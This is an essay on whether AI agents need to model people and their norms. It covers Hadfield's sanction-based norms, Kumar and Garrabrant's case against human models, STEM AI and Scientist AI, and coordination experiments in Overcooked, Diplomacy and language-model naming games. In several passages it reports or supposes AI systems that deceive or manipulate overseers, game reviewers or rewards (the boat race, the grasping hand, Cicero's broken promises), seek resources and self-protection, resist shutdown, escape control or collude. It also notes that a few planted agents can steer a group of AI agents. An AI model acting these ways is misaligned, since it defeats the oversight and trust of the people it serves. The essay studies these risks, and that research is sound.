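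The two accounts differ over what goes on inside the agent. Hadfield's agent predicts how others will classify an action and weighs the likely punishment. Leibo and colleagues think people mostly do what usually comes next in a situation of that kind, much as a language model continues a text. If they are right, a language model is already the right type of system, and it will usually fail by losing track of which situation it is in. A joke that suits a comedy writer's assistant doesn't suit a customer-service agent. Their account also covers friends and families, whose standards depend on their own history. When friends take turns paying for dinner, an outsider can't work out from general norms whose turn it is.

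In December 2025, Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Ryan Lowe and colleagues proposed "thick models of value" in "Full-Stack Alignment". They consider both preference rankings and unstructured lists of written values too thin to represent what people care about. A thick model would have enough structure to tell a lasting value from a passing wish and to work out what the value implies in a new setting. The paper lists normatively competent agents as one application. Their account gives more weight than the other two to whether people would endorse a norm on reflection. If an office customarily leaves its newest employee out of meetings, an agent that only tracked sanctions would learn to do the same, but an agent with a thick model could notice that the custom conflicts with the fairness the office claims to value.

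### When the community is wrong

That example is mild, but real communities have enforced slavery and segregation. The Hadfield-Weingast model describes how any stable order works, so it fits a caste system as well as a democracy. Leibo and colleagues accept that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour. Norms can also be merely out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses teaching agents norms from children's stories, and warns that stories only ten or twenty years old may contain ideas about parenting that people have since dropped. A robot that couldn't discard those ideas quickly might help them persist.

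Hadfield has a good reply to the problem of outdated norms, since an agent that works out the norms as it acts will notice a change sooner than one that learned them once. For unjust norms, she and her co-authors rely on democracy, and want agents to support orders in which people have equal standing and can change the rules. They also say that agents must be able to tell a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake. But these commitments come from outside the model, and an agent would need them in addition to normative competence. The objection is therefore strong against making agents comply with whatever norms they find, but it has little force against making them able to recognise those norms, because even an agent that refuses to join in an injustice has to know what the people around it expect.

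### Agents that punish

Hadfield and her co-authors also want AI agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to buy from a company that ignores court orders. In their model, bystanders sustain norms, so if AI agents replace many bystanders, people will have less reason to comply unless the agents respond to violations too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly asked whether large numbers of self-driving cars that ignored the informal customs of the road might weaken those customs for human drivers.

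An agent may punish the wrong party, and many copies of it may do so at once. If a thousand retailers use the same model, and their agents all act on a false rumour that a supplier hasn't paid its taxes, the supplier could be out of business before a court has looked at the evidence. A supplier would lose only one customer if a single shopkeeper believed the rumour, and human bystanders make different mistakes from one another. The proposed institutions would help by giving agents something more reliable than rumour to act on, and Hadfield and her co-authors don't want agents to press trading partners about party politics. Even so, it would be prudent to limit agents to mild, reversible responses, such as pausing an order and telling the retailer why.

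### Agents that nobody can punish

Sanctions work on people because people have something to lose. A program doesn't need a job or friends, and if it gets a bad reputation, it may be able to continue under a new name. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that penalties imposed from outside seem hard to transfer to AI. For today's commercial agents, sanctions can still affect the person or company the agent acts for. A retailer whose agent takes bribes will lose customers and may end up in court, so it has a reason to choose a better agent.

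This doesn't help with an agent that has escaped its principal's control or is too powerful for anyone to punish. In the earlier calculation, if the penalty is 0 instead of 50, the agent always gains by breaking the norm, however certain it is that people will object. Such an agent could judge very accurately what people condemn and do it anyway. Only compliance that its designers had managed to build in would restrain it, so normative competence adds the least protection against the most dangerous AI systems.

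### Whether written principles are enough

Some people think that designers can make agents trustworthy without having them learn norms from sanctions. The best-known set of written principles is Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic writes that rules are predictable and easy to check but "can lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly", whereas judgement can adapt to new situations (quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, 2026). It therefore combines a few absolute prohibitions with an attempt to give the model good values and judgement. A defender could add that people can read and criticise a published document, but not the conclusions an agent has drawn from its colleagues' moods.

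In "Law-Following AI" (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal only within the law and should refuse illegal orders, above all when it works for a government. Officials who refuse such orders have long protected people against tyranny, and replacing them with obedient AI agents could remove that protection. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that current models can read laws as written, whereas earlier scholars imagined translating statutes into computer code.

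Kevin Baum and colleagues want agents to act for reasons that people can inspect. In "Acting for the Right Reasons" (2024), they describe a reinforcement learning agent with a shield that blocks any action that conflicts with the moral reasons the agent recognises. When the agent gets a case wrong, a human judge tells it which reason it missed, and the shield changes accordingly. This lets people explain the agent's actions by the moral reasons it recognises, rather than by the fact that others would have disapproved.

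Hadfield's supporters can reply that somebody still has to apply the principles. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that no list fully determines which principle takes priority when two conflict, or what to do when none clearly fits, so the people who label the training data make the real decisions. An agent at the second branch with a principle of respecting colleagues' property would still have to decide whether a duplicate file counts as their property. The law probably doesn't forbid deleting it, and a human judge from another office would give the wrong answer.

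The reply shows that interpreting written principles sometimes depends on local custom, but not that agents should learn mainly from sanctions. If a custom is harmless and unwritten, as with the folders, an agent has to learn it from the people who follow it or be told about it. Telling the agent may work better for now, since *NormGym* (2026) reports that strong models largely follow stated norms but struggle to infer unstated ones. If a custom is corrupt, fixed principles are safer. In a town where every buyer takes bribes and nobody objects, an agent that learned from sanctions would take the crypto payment, whereas following the law would lead it to refuse.

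## The view that advanced AI is safer without models of people

An agent must understand people to infer their intentions and learn their norms. Some researchers worry that this understanding makes a badly built agent more dangerous, so they recommend developing advanced systems without it. They assume that such a system could still be very capable in at least some fields, and they accept that it might be of little use in an office.

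Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for this view in a 2019 essay, *Thoughts on Human Models*. A human model is any part of an AI system that represents human preferences, judgement, thought or behaviour. Nearly all the practical safety proposals of the time, including assistance games, had human models built in. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore wanted more practical work on systems that don't learn from people, though they did not want researchers to stop working on those that do.

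They distinguish what people want on reflection from proxies for it, such as whether someone approves of a plan after a brief look. They argue that a human model captures the proxy. A system could predict almost perfectly which plans people will approve and still know little about which plans are good for them.

### Less independent audits

In Kumar and Garrabrant's main example, an AI system designs the public transport for a new city. The developers first run it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, on data from invented cities. Its designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these designs more if the system had no human model. A system that models what reviewers like may have produced a design that only looks good to them, and the reviewers have only their own judgement to check it with. They compare this to a student who prepares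 for a test by studying past tests, which makes the score weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 1 design in 100 is good, and that reviewers pass 90 per cent of good designs and 5 per cent of bad ones. Out of 10,000 designs, they pass 90 of the 100 good ones and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones, so about 15 per cent of the designs that pass are good. Now suppose the system's knowledge of the reviewers helps it hide flaws, and half of the bad designs pass. The reviewers then pass 4,950 bad designs and the same 90 good ones, so only about 2 per cent of the designs that pass are good. Passing review has become weak evidence that a design is good, because good designs are now less than twice as likely to pass as bad ones, when before they were 18 times as likely.

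The example assumes that the system uses what it knows to win approval, that good designs pass equally often in both cases, and that the reviewers don't change their checks. It also assumes that knowing about people doesn't improve the designs, which is doubtful because the designs are for human passengers. If that knowledge raised the share of good designs from 1 in 100 to about 9 in 100, a design that passed would be as trustworthy as one from a system without it. Reviewers can also measure some things, such as journey times in a simulation, regardless of how persuasive the design is.

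Kumar and Garrabrant concede that removing human models wouldn't completely solve the problem. When reviewers reject a design, developers debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions that happen to fool the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when people reject a version, whereas a system with a model of its reviewers can test every candidate design against that model before anyone sees it.

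### Bugs, manipulation and threats

Even developers with a correct theory of safe AI could make mistakes when they build it. Kumar and Garrabrant expect such mistakes to change how a system uses its knowledge, so they would rather it had little knowledge of what people value. Suppose a bug makes a system pursue its objective without limit and also reverses the objective's sign. If the objective is about human preferences, the system now has a reason to seek out what people most want to avoid. A system with an objective about abstract puzzles has no particular reason to do that, although the result may still be disastrous.

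OpenAI had a harmless accident of this kind in 2019, while training a language model on human ratings. A bug reversed the reward, but it also reversed a penalty that normally keeps the text fluent, so the text stayed fluent. OpenAI had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. With the sign reversed, ratings meant to steer the model away from text people didn't want trained it to produce that text.

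A bug could also lead a system to hide its activities or manipulate its operators, and both are easier for a system that can predict what people will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space". For example, if the agent on the shared drive knows that the manager looks only at the percentage figure, it can use this to write her a clearer report or to mislead her, and an agent that does one differs little in design from an agent that does the other. An agent that knew nothing about her would first have to find out what she checks.

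Their argument about threats is more about what a system values than what it knows. If an AI system gives great weight to people's welfare, an outsider can try to control it by threatening to hurt them. That threat would be useless against a system that cares only about proofs. But a system can be vulnerable in this way without having a bug. Anyone who cares about others is open to the same pressure, and people don't usually conclude that they should stop caring.

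### Minds inside the model

Kumar and Garrabrant's two remaining worries are about what a human model might contain. One is that a very detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such simulated beings "mind crime", and a system that tested thousands of plans by simulating people's reactions could commit it on a large scale. This is possible only if a computation can feel, which is disputed. It also depends on how detailed the model is, and an agent can predict that Priya will be angry about her renders without simulating her brain.

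The other worry is that a model of an agent may itself become an agent. To predict what a good planner will do, a system may have to search for good plans, and part of it could end up pursuing goals nobody intended. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly.

### What such a system could do

Kumar and Garrabrant devote much of their essay to the difficulties with their proposal. Even if an AI system could prove any theorem or build any object atom by atom, somebody would still have to turn what people want into exact problems for it to solve, without help from any system that models people. Those specifications would have gaps, as the reward did in the vase example.

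Models of people are also hard to keep out of an AI system. The transport problem involves moving people around, so a system can hardly solve it without learning something about them. Even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who set them, especially if those people chose the puzzles to represent human problems. Developers may also want a system to reproduce certain human ways of thinking because they work well, and the system could then acquire human preferences too.

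Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people either very well or not at all, so they would make this decision early in a system's design. Limited usefulness seems the most serious of the difficulties they list, because a company that gives up human models also gives up most of the market for assistants.

### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turns the idea into a plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings with transparency tools to check that it never models anything outside its sandbox.

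Hubinger doubts that the training objective is safe. The best possible solver of such problems would probably seek resources and protect itself, since both help with almost any goal, and this would bring it into conflict with people. The plan therefore relies on inspection to keep the system from developing this way. Confining its thoughts to the sandbox isn't quite enough, because it could still create another system that thinks about the world outside. Hubinger suggests either preventing the system from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or ensuring that every such search is limited to the immediate task. He expects both to be easier in a system that doesn't model people, since modelling an agent may make a system more like one.

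Hubinger is more optimistic about what STEM AI could produce. Advances in protein folding or nanotechnology might be worth more than anything else advanced AI could offer, and might cure major diseases. But STEM AI is the only one of the 11 proposals that can't help with alignment research, because its safety depends on never thinking about people, which rules out thinking about how to align AI with them. It could supply technology that makes other advanced AI easier to build without making it safer. Hubinger suggests the system could possibly be directed towards technology that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, which means copying a person's brain into a computer. He is unsure whether this would work, and it would bring back the worry about simulated minds.

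### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

By the time Garrabrant discussed the idea with Rohin Shah in 2021, his main reason for it had changed. He now thought that a system without human models would be easier to inspect. He thought that with twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether it is thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. Researchers might therefore be able to enforce a ban on all thoughts about people, but not a ban on manipulation alone.

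Shah replied that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and much less on who trains it. As a test case, he and Garrabrant used iterated amplification, a method in which people use an AI system to help them break hard questions into easier ones, and the next version learns from the answers. Shah thought a physics system trained this way could end up with fairly little information about people. Garrabrant pointed out that people also oversee how the system reasons, which gives it information about them even when the task doesn't.

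Shah said he hadn't appreciated this before, and restated it more generally. If developers reward only results, such as whether a prediction in physics comes true, the feedback can be almost independent of people. If they also judge the reasoning, the system will learn what its overseers find convincing or suspicious. He guessed that judging the reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, though he said he had made up the figure. It would make almost no difference to a sales system, because sales already requires so much knowledge of people.

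Developers who want to build a system without models of people therefore face a dilemma, because overseeing its reasoning teaches it about people, but without oversight it may learn to reason in ways that nobody understands. Formal mathematics partly avoids this problem, since checking a proof in Lean reveals nothing about a human reviewer. But the check shows only that the steps are valid, not what else the system was computing when it chose them.

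Garrabrant didn't claim to know which risk was greater and wanted research on both. Shah was more hopeful about oversight, and thought plans based on it were over a hundred times more likely to work. He also expected an AI's ignorance of people to offer less protection as systems improved. A system only somewhat more intelligent than people would, he thought, struggle to trick them if it had never learned about them, but a far more intelligent one that sought resources would have a reason to study people and could do so quickly. Garrabrant accepted that developers couldn't rely on ignorance forever, because at some point human values have to shape the future. Shah agreed that it was worth steering AI towards work such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

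### Systems that learn from human text

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant still hoped to influence whether advanced AI would develop human models by default. They thought a system trained in computer-generated virtual worlds was much less likely to develop them than one trained on human text and video. Developers of the leading systems chose to train them on human text. Writing is human behaviour, so a system that predicts it has a human model by definition, whether or not it reasons about people's beliefs.

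In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained to continue human text may also absorb the writers' goals and some writers' tendency to lie. It learns to imitate many kinds of people, and a prompt can make it imitate one who would deceive others or resist being switched off. The model's designers can't anticipate every prompt, so they can't be sure which kind of person it will imitate.

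STEM AI in Hubinger's strict sense exists mainly in narrow systems, such as Shah's example of AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes. Bengio and colleagues think developers might operate even narrow agents safely if limits on what the agents know and can do make a loss of control unlikely enough, though they warn that several narrow systems could collude. Neither AlphaFold nor these narrow agents would be a general system that knows nothing about people.

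Developers could try to remove the knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. Much of the work on unlearning has aimed at dangerous facts and offensive language. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) treats these as different problems, because a model represents factual knowledge and toxic language differently. Offensive output, for example, arises largely in a network's later layers, and researchers can reduce it by subtracting certain patterns of activity there. Knowledge of how people think would probably be harder to remove than either. It helps a model predict almost any text, and a model without it might not understand its instructions.

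### Scientist AI

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to keep AI's knowledge about people but remove any reason for it to use that knowledge against them. He and his colleagues call their design Scientist AI. They argue that an agent must have intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals to be dangerous. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but its only action would be to estimate probabilities, and it would have no preference about what happens next.

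Most current assistants learn partly from human approval. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio's team is developing the design, argues that training a model to please people makes it "care" about the effects of its answers, which leads to flattery and unintended goals. Scientist AI would instead learn to explain why people say and do things, without imitating them or seeking their approval. Asked whether Priya will think her renders are gone if someone moves them without a note, it might give a probability of 90 per cent. It would have to represent her beliefs to answer, but its training would not have rewarded it for influencing them.

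The first of the design's two changes to training is to convert ordinary text into records of who said what. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The system would record as fact that the company said so on a certain date, and would separately estimate whether the product is safe. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI* that if the internet filled with claims that the Earth is flat, the system would learn more about the people making them but would not necessarily believe them.

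The other change is that developers may not reward the system, or choose between versions of it, according to what happened after people used its predictions. They can add those events to the data for a later version, but only as ordinary evidence. But when a prediction affects what people do, as an election forecast might, a system that learned to be accurate could learn to make its forecasts come true. Fornasiere and colleagues would instead train it on hypothetical questions, such as how likely a candidate would be to win if the system announced a 60 per cent chance. They admit that judging the answers accurately is an open problem.

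### How far the safety argument goes

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. In their design, a filter withholds an answer if the system estimates that giving it would raise the risk of harm too much. To cause a serious harm that takes many steps, a predictor would have to underestimate the risk again and again, in a coordinated way. They prove, under stated assumptions, that

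probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, among networks with random initial settings. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because coordinated errors rarely arise by chance, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. These arguments are plausible, but the system they describe doesn't exist yet. For example, the paper states what the conversion of text must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method.

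The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse by people or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. The difference from Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal matters most for misuse. A system that knows nothing about people can't help anyone manipulate them, but according to the 2025 paper, someone could use Scientist AI to model voters and write propaganda. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could refuse questions about how agents behave, including requests to predict what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. The system would still have the knowledge needed to answer them.

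The audit problem could also return. Suppose a developer asked the predictor how likely reviewers were to approve each of a million transport designs, then submitted the one with the highest probability. Even if every prediction were accurate, the design would have been chosen for its appeal to reviewers. Scientist AI has an advantage here because its designers want all such selection to happen in ordinary, readable code, where an inspector could see that the developer had selected for approval.

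*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the design as a bet that developers can direct growing capability into explanation and prediction instead of open-ended action. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, the main practical objection had been that people want agents. Bengio now believes he can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees, but the 2026 proof doesn't cover such agents. Other critics cited in the interview's introduction expect the design to arrive too late, because the leading systems are improving so quickly and cost so much to match.

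## How agents perform when they do not model their partners

Researchers can test whether an agent needs to understand others to succeed at tasks with them. They train two agents, only one of which has to predict people during training, then give each a new partner. Most of these experiments use games, and the results depend heavily on whether the players are competing or cooperating.

### A shared kitchen

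The usual test of cooperation is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks earn 20 points each time they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and deliver it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared agents that learned only by self-play, playing with copies of themselves as AlphaZero did, with an agent that learned with a model of human play. To build the model, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players in half of the data. A second network, trained on the other half, stood in for a person during tests.

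The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in. They struggled even to match an agent that imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better.

The pattern was the same but weaker with 60 real people. The agent trained with the human model beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly equalled the best of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap shrank because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. The researchers also excluded 41 games because many participants had been getting in the agent's way instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over the ordinary self-play agent is just short of statistical significance.

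The self-play agents failed because they acted as if their partners would behave like them. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited beside it while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

The human model that helped was crude. It only predicted a person's next move from the state of the kitchen, without representing beliefs or intentions, which is the simplest of the five abilities in the shared drive example. A bad model could also hurt performance. When the researchers gave an imitator to an agent that planned its moves in advance, the agent relied on it too heavily and often got stuck in a loop with the stand-in, delivering little or nothing.

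### Two conventions

A small game shows why practising with copies is not enough. Two cooks meet in the ring-shaped kitchen, and each goes clockwise or anticlockwise. Both get 100 points if they choose the same direction, and both lose 50 if they collide. (These are the payoffs that *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) uses in a similar game for language models.)

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
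|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes clockwise** | 100 | −50 |
| **Agent goes anticlockwise** | −50 | 100 |

An agent that follows either convention gets the best possible payoff, 100, when its partner shares that convention, and −50 when its partner doesn't. If the partner goes clockwise with probability p, the average payoff is 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50 for going clockwise and 100 − 150p for going anticlockwise, so clockwise is better whenever p is more than one half.

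An agent that trains with copies of itself settles on one direction by chance and then earns 100 every round. If half of its future partners use the other direction, it will average only 25 with them. More self-play won't help, because nothing in its training games shows that anyone might go the other way.

An agent that plans for perfect play can score less than it expects when a partner makes a mistake, but not when an opponent does. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an agent prepares for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, it expects 8 points with a perfect partner but gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

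An agent could avoid most of the loss in the kitchen without knowing anything about its partner's beliefs, by copying whatever the partner did last. If the partner never changes direction, the agent would lose 50 points at most once and earn at least 850 in ten rounds. But two agents that both follow this rule and start in opposite directions will swap directions every round and keep colliding, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside the same way. To escape, they need either some randomness or an agent that predicts its partner's switch and stays put. When both partners are adapting, it therefore helps to consider what the other one expects.

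### Good partners without human data

Later methods weakened the conclusion that agents need human data. One of them, fictitious co-play, trains several self-play agents separately so that they develop different habits, and saves earlier, less skilled versions of each. It then trains a new agent to cooperate with all of them. Other methods deliberately make the training partners more different from one another.

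Agents trained this way can still be inflexible. *PopGen* (2026) paired several agents with scripted partners that do only part of the work. Some partners plate and serve soup but never fetch onions, so the agent should fill the pot. The self-play agent added no onions, and agents from two older population methods, including fictitious co-play, also did little. An agent trained with a more varied population added about five onions per game.

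Carroll and colleagues guessed in 2019 that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many different kitchens, because habits that suit only one kitchen would stop working. Kunal Jha and colleagues tested this in 2025 with computer-generated kitchens and found that a self-play agent trained in them coordinated well with people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined varied kitchens with varied partners. Seventy-three people played with six agents in two kitchens. The new agent scored highest, although it had never trained in either kitchen or learned from human games, and people rated it the most adaptable. The other five agents hadn't trained with a human model either, so the study doesn't show whether human data would have helped more.

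These results count against the claim that an agent must learn from people before it can work with them. They are weaker evidence that an agent can work without a model of its partner, because Zhang and colleagues' agent developed one. During training, it had to predict how the kitchen would look a moment later, which depends partly on what the partner does. It came to predict people's movements better than chance, and the researchers could read a rough estimate of the partner's skill from its internal state. The agent also acted on that estimate, dropping its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled and relying on the partner to finish the other pot. With a beginner, it tended to complete one soup itself. Agents trained without the prediction task coordinated less well with unfamiliar agents.

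Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent tracks general skill more than specific intentions. Modelling a partner in more detail doesn't always help. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes an agent that identifies its partner's strategy, but in one kitchen a simpler agent trained for a whole population did better. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that teams of a person and an agent generally scored below teams of two agents, and attributes this to differences in how well people knew the game.

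### Diplomacy with and without allies

The board game Diplomacy allows a cleaner comparison because people play it both with two players and as a seven-player game of alliances. In the seven-player game, a player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support order must match the attack exactly, so the support fails if the allies choose different plans.

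In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version, it averaged 78 per cent against top human players. They then trained it on the seven-player game without messages and tested it against SearchBot, an earlier agent that had learned from human games. An agent as good as its opponents should score about 14.3 per cent, or one seventh.

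| One agent | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| An agent trained on human games, then by self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |

SearchBot did terribly among six DORAs, so weakness alone doesn't explain DORA's poor results. Each agent did badly among players with different habits. Even two DORAs trained in the same way did badly together, just as two cooks may have learned to move in different directions. The last agent in the table also improved through self-play, but it started with human habits and so could work with players who shared them.

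The next agent, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for straying too far from a network that imitated people. A strong penalty makes the agent play like an ordinary person, while a weak one lets it pursue its own advantage. Diplodocus assumed that the other players played more like people than it did, so it could predict them without copying their mistakes. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested it in 200 games with 62 people. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among all players with more than two games.

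### What predicted intentions added to Cicero

Meta's Cicero played the full game of Diplomacy, including private messages between players. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), it scored more than twice the human average across 40 online games and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game. Meta trained its language model on messages from about 40,000 human games.

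Cicero uses the board and the conversation to predict what each player will do, considering both how good a move is and how likely people are to make it. It then chooses a plan for itself and one for the player it is writing to. For that player, it picks the move that helps Cicero most among those the player seems likely to accept. The language model then writes a message to fit this pair of plans, called an intent. For example, if Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, it asks Italy for support there. Filters then discard messages that make no sense or would damage Cicero's position.

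Experts judged messages written for 126 game situations. With intents, the share of messages consistent with Cicero's plan rose from 83 to 93 per cent, and the share of especially good messages rose from 29 to 37 per cent. These figures measure the quality of the messages, not how many games were won.

Cicero's conversation may have contributed little to its victories. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) found that Cicero won nearly every game against people, but mainly through tactics. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, which could easily be chance, whereas playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Copies probably have less to gain from talking than strangers do, because they already share the same habits. Cicero's tactics also depended on predicting people, so the study is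 stronger evidence against the importance of persuasion to its success than against the importance of modelling human play.

Diplomacy agents can now be built on existing language models. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, got ordinary language models to play full games with messages and no special training, and the larger models did best. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, report outperforming Cicero with a language model fine-tuned on 1.5 per cent of the data Cicero needed. All these models had learned from human text, so none is an example of an agent without a model of humans.

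### Conventions among language models

Groups of language models can also develop conventions. In a 2025 study, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired models at random and asked each to pick a name from a list. Both gained points if they picked the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each model remembered only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group. The whole population still settled on one name. Populations could also favour a particular name when individual models showed no such preference, a result that *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes as a collective bias.

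Agents can agree on a word without any theory of mind. In a much older simulation, the minimal naming game, a speaker says a word to a hearer. If the hearer knows the word, both forget all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to a list. Programs that follow only this rule end up agreeing. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that the language models that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times faster than these programs. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaces each model with a table of how likely that model is to choose each word after any recent history. These agents can't reason about one another, and the shape of the network that connects them affects whether they agree.

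Giordano De Marzo and colleagues found that models settle on a shared choice only if the group is below a certain size, which differs between models. A convention can also be easy to overturn. In one run of the 2026 benchmark, chosen as an illustration, six agents that always used a new name converted a population of 24 in 162 interactions. *Indirect tipping* (2026) treats such minorities as a way to attack groups of AI agents. An attacker who knows how the agents copy each other could use a few of them to steer the rest.

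### Sharing a lake

Agents that can agree on a name may still fail to share a resource, because each gains by taking more. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested this with GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents fish in the same lake. The lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so they can fish indefinitely and catch 120 tonnes each per year. If each takes 12, the lake shrinks to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and the agents empty it in the third, having caught only 32 tonnes each.

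Only the strongest of the 15 models tested kept the resource going, and even the best lasted the full year in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Conversation between the agents was critical to success. Piatti and colleagues traced most failures to models not working out how their catch would affect the group in the long term. Agents did considerably better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone took the same amount. That question is about arithmetic and fairness, so an agent can answer it without knowing what other agents believe.

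These were 2024 models. Newer ones reason far better but may not cooperate more. In "Corrupted by Reasoning" (2025), several of the same researchers had models decide how much to pay into a common fund. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated much less than some ordinary models.

### Failures with and without measurements

People who think agents need social understanding expect an agent without it to fail in several ways. The best documented is poor coordination, which the Overcooked and Diplomacy experiments measured directly. On the shared drive, the agent might move the video team's files to one server while the team is moving them to another, though either plan would be sensible if the other side knew about it.

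Others can also exploit an agent whose habits they have learned. DORA beat top human players at two-player Diplomacy, but Bakhtin and colleagues then trained opponents to beat it, and the best of these won 90.5 per cent of their games against it. DORA's strategy stayed fixed while they trained. It is only an inference that modelling its opponents would have protected DORA, and a good enough random strategy might have done so too.

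Most evidence that agents take instructions too literally comes from agents trained on rewards, not from agents given spoken requests. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever hitting the same targets, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. It is only an inference that an office agent would take a request to "free up space" too literally, and a doubtful one for language models, which have learned from text what people usually mean.

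Agents can also cause side effects that nobody told them to avoid. In a set of simple test worlds that DeepMind published in 2017, agents took the shortest route to their goal and pushed a box into a corner where nobody could get it out. *NormGym* has since looked at effects on bystanders in tests of language models. However, the boat and box examples don't show whether the agents didn't know what people wanted or were indifferent to it. Neither agent's reward gave it a reason to behave differently, so it might have done the same even if it had known exactly what people wanted.

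An agent can mislead people without knowing that they have beliefs. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using the judgements of people who watched short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. It had no model of the viewers. Training reinforced the movements they approved of, and some of those movements fooled them. Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that this kind of risk would remain in systems without models of people.

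Cicero could predict people but still misled them. *AI Deception* (2023) describes it making a promise it never intended to keep and breaking a non-aggression agreement. Its designers built it to write messages that matched its current plan, but it replanned whenever it sent or received a message, so it could also break promises that had matched its plan when it made them. Wongkamjan and colleagues found it less deceptive than its human opponents.

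## Whether current models can reason about mental states and act on it

Cicero and the Overcooked agents could predict what people would do, but each learned to do this for only one game. Language models learn about people from many kinds of text, so they might be able to reason about beliefs in situations they weren't trained for. Researchers have tested this for several years and still disagree about what the results mean.

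### Popcorn in a transparent bag

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text. He had given them two kinds of false-belief task. One was like the Sally-Anne test, in which someone moves an object while a character is away. In the other, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's best models, solved most of the tasks.

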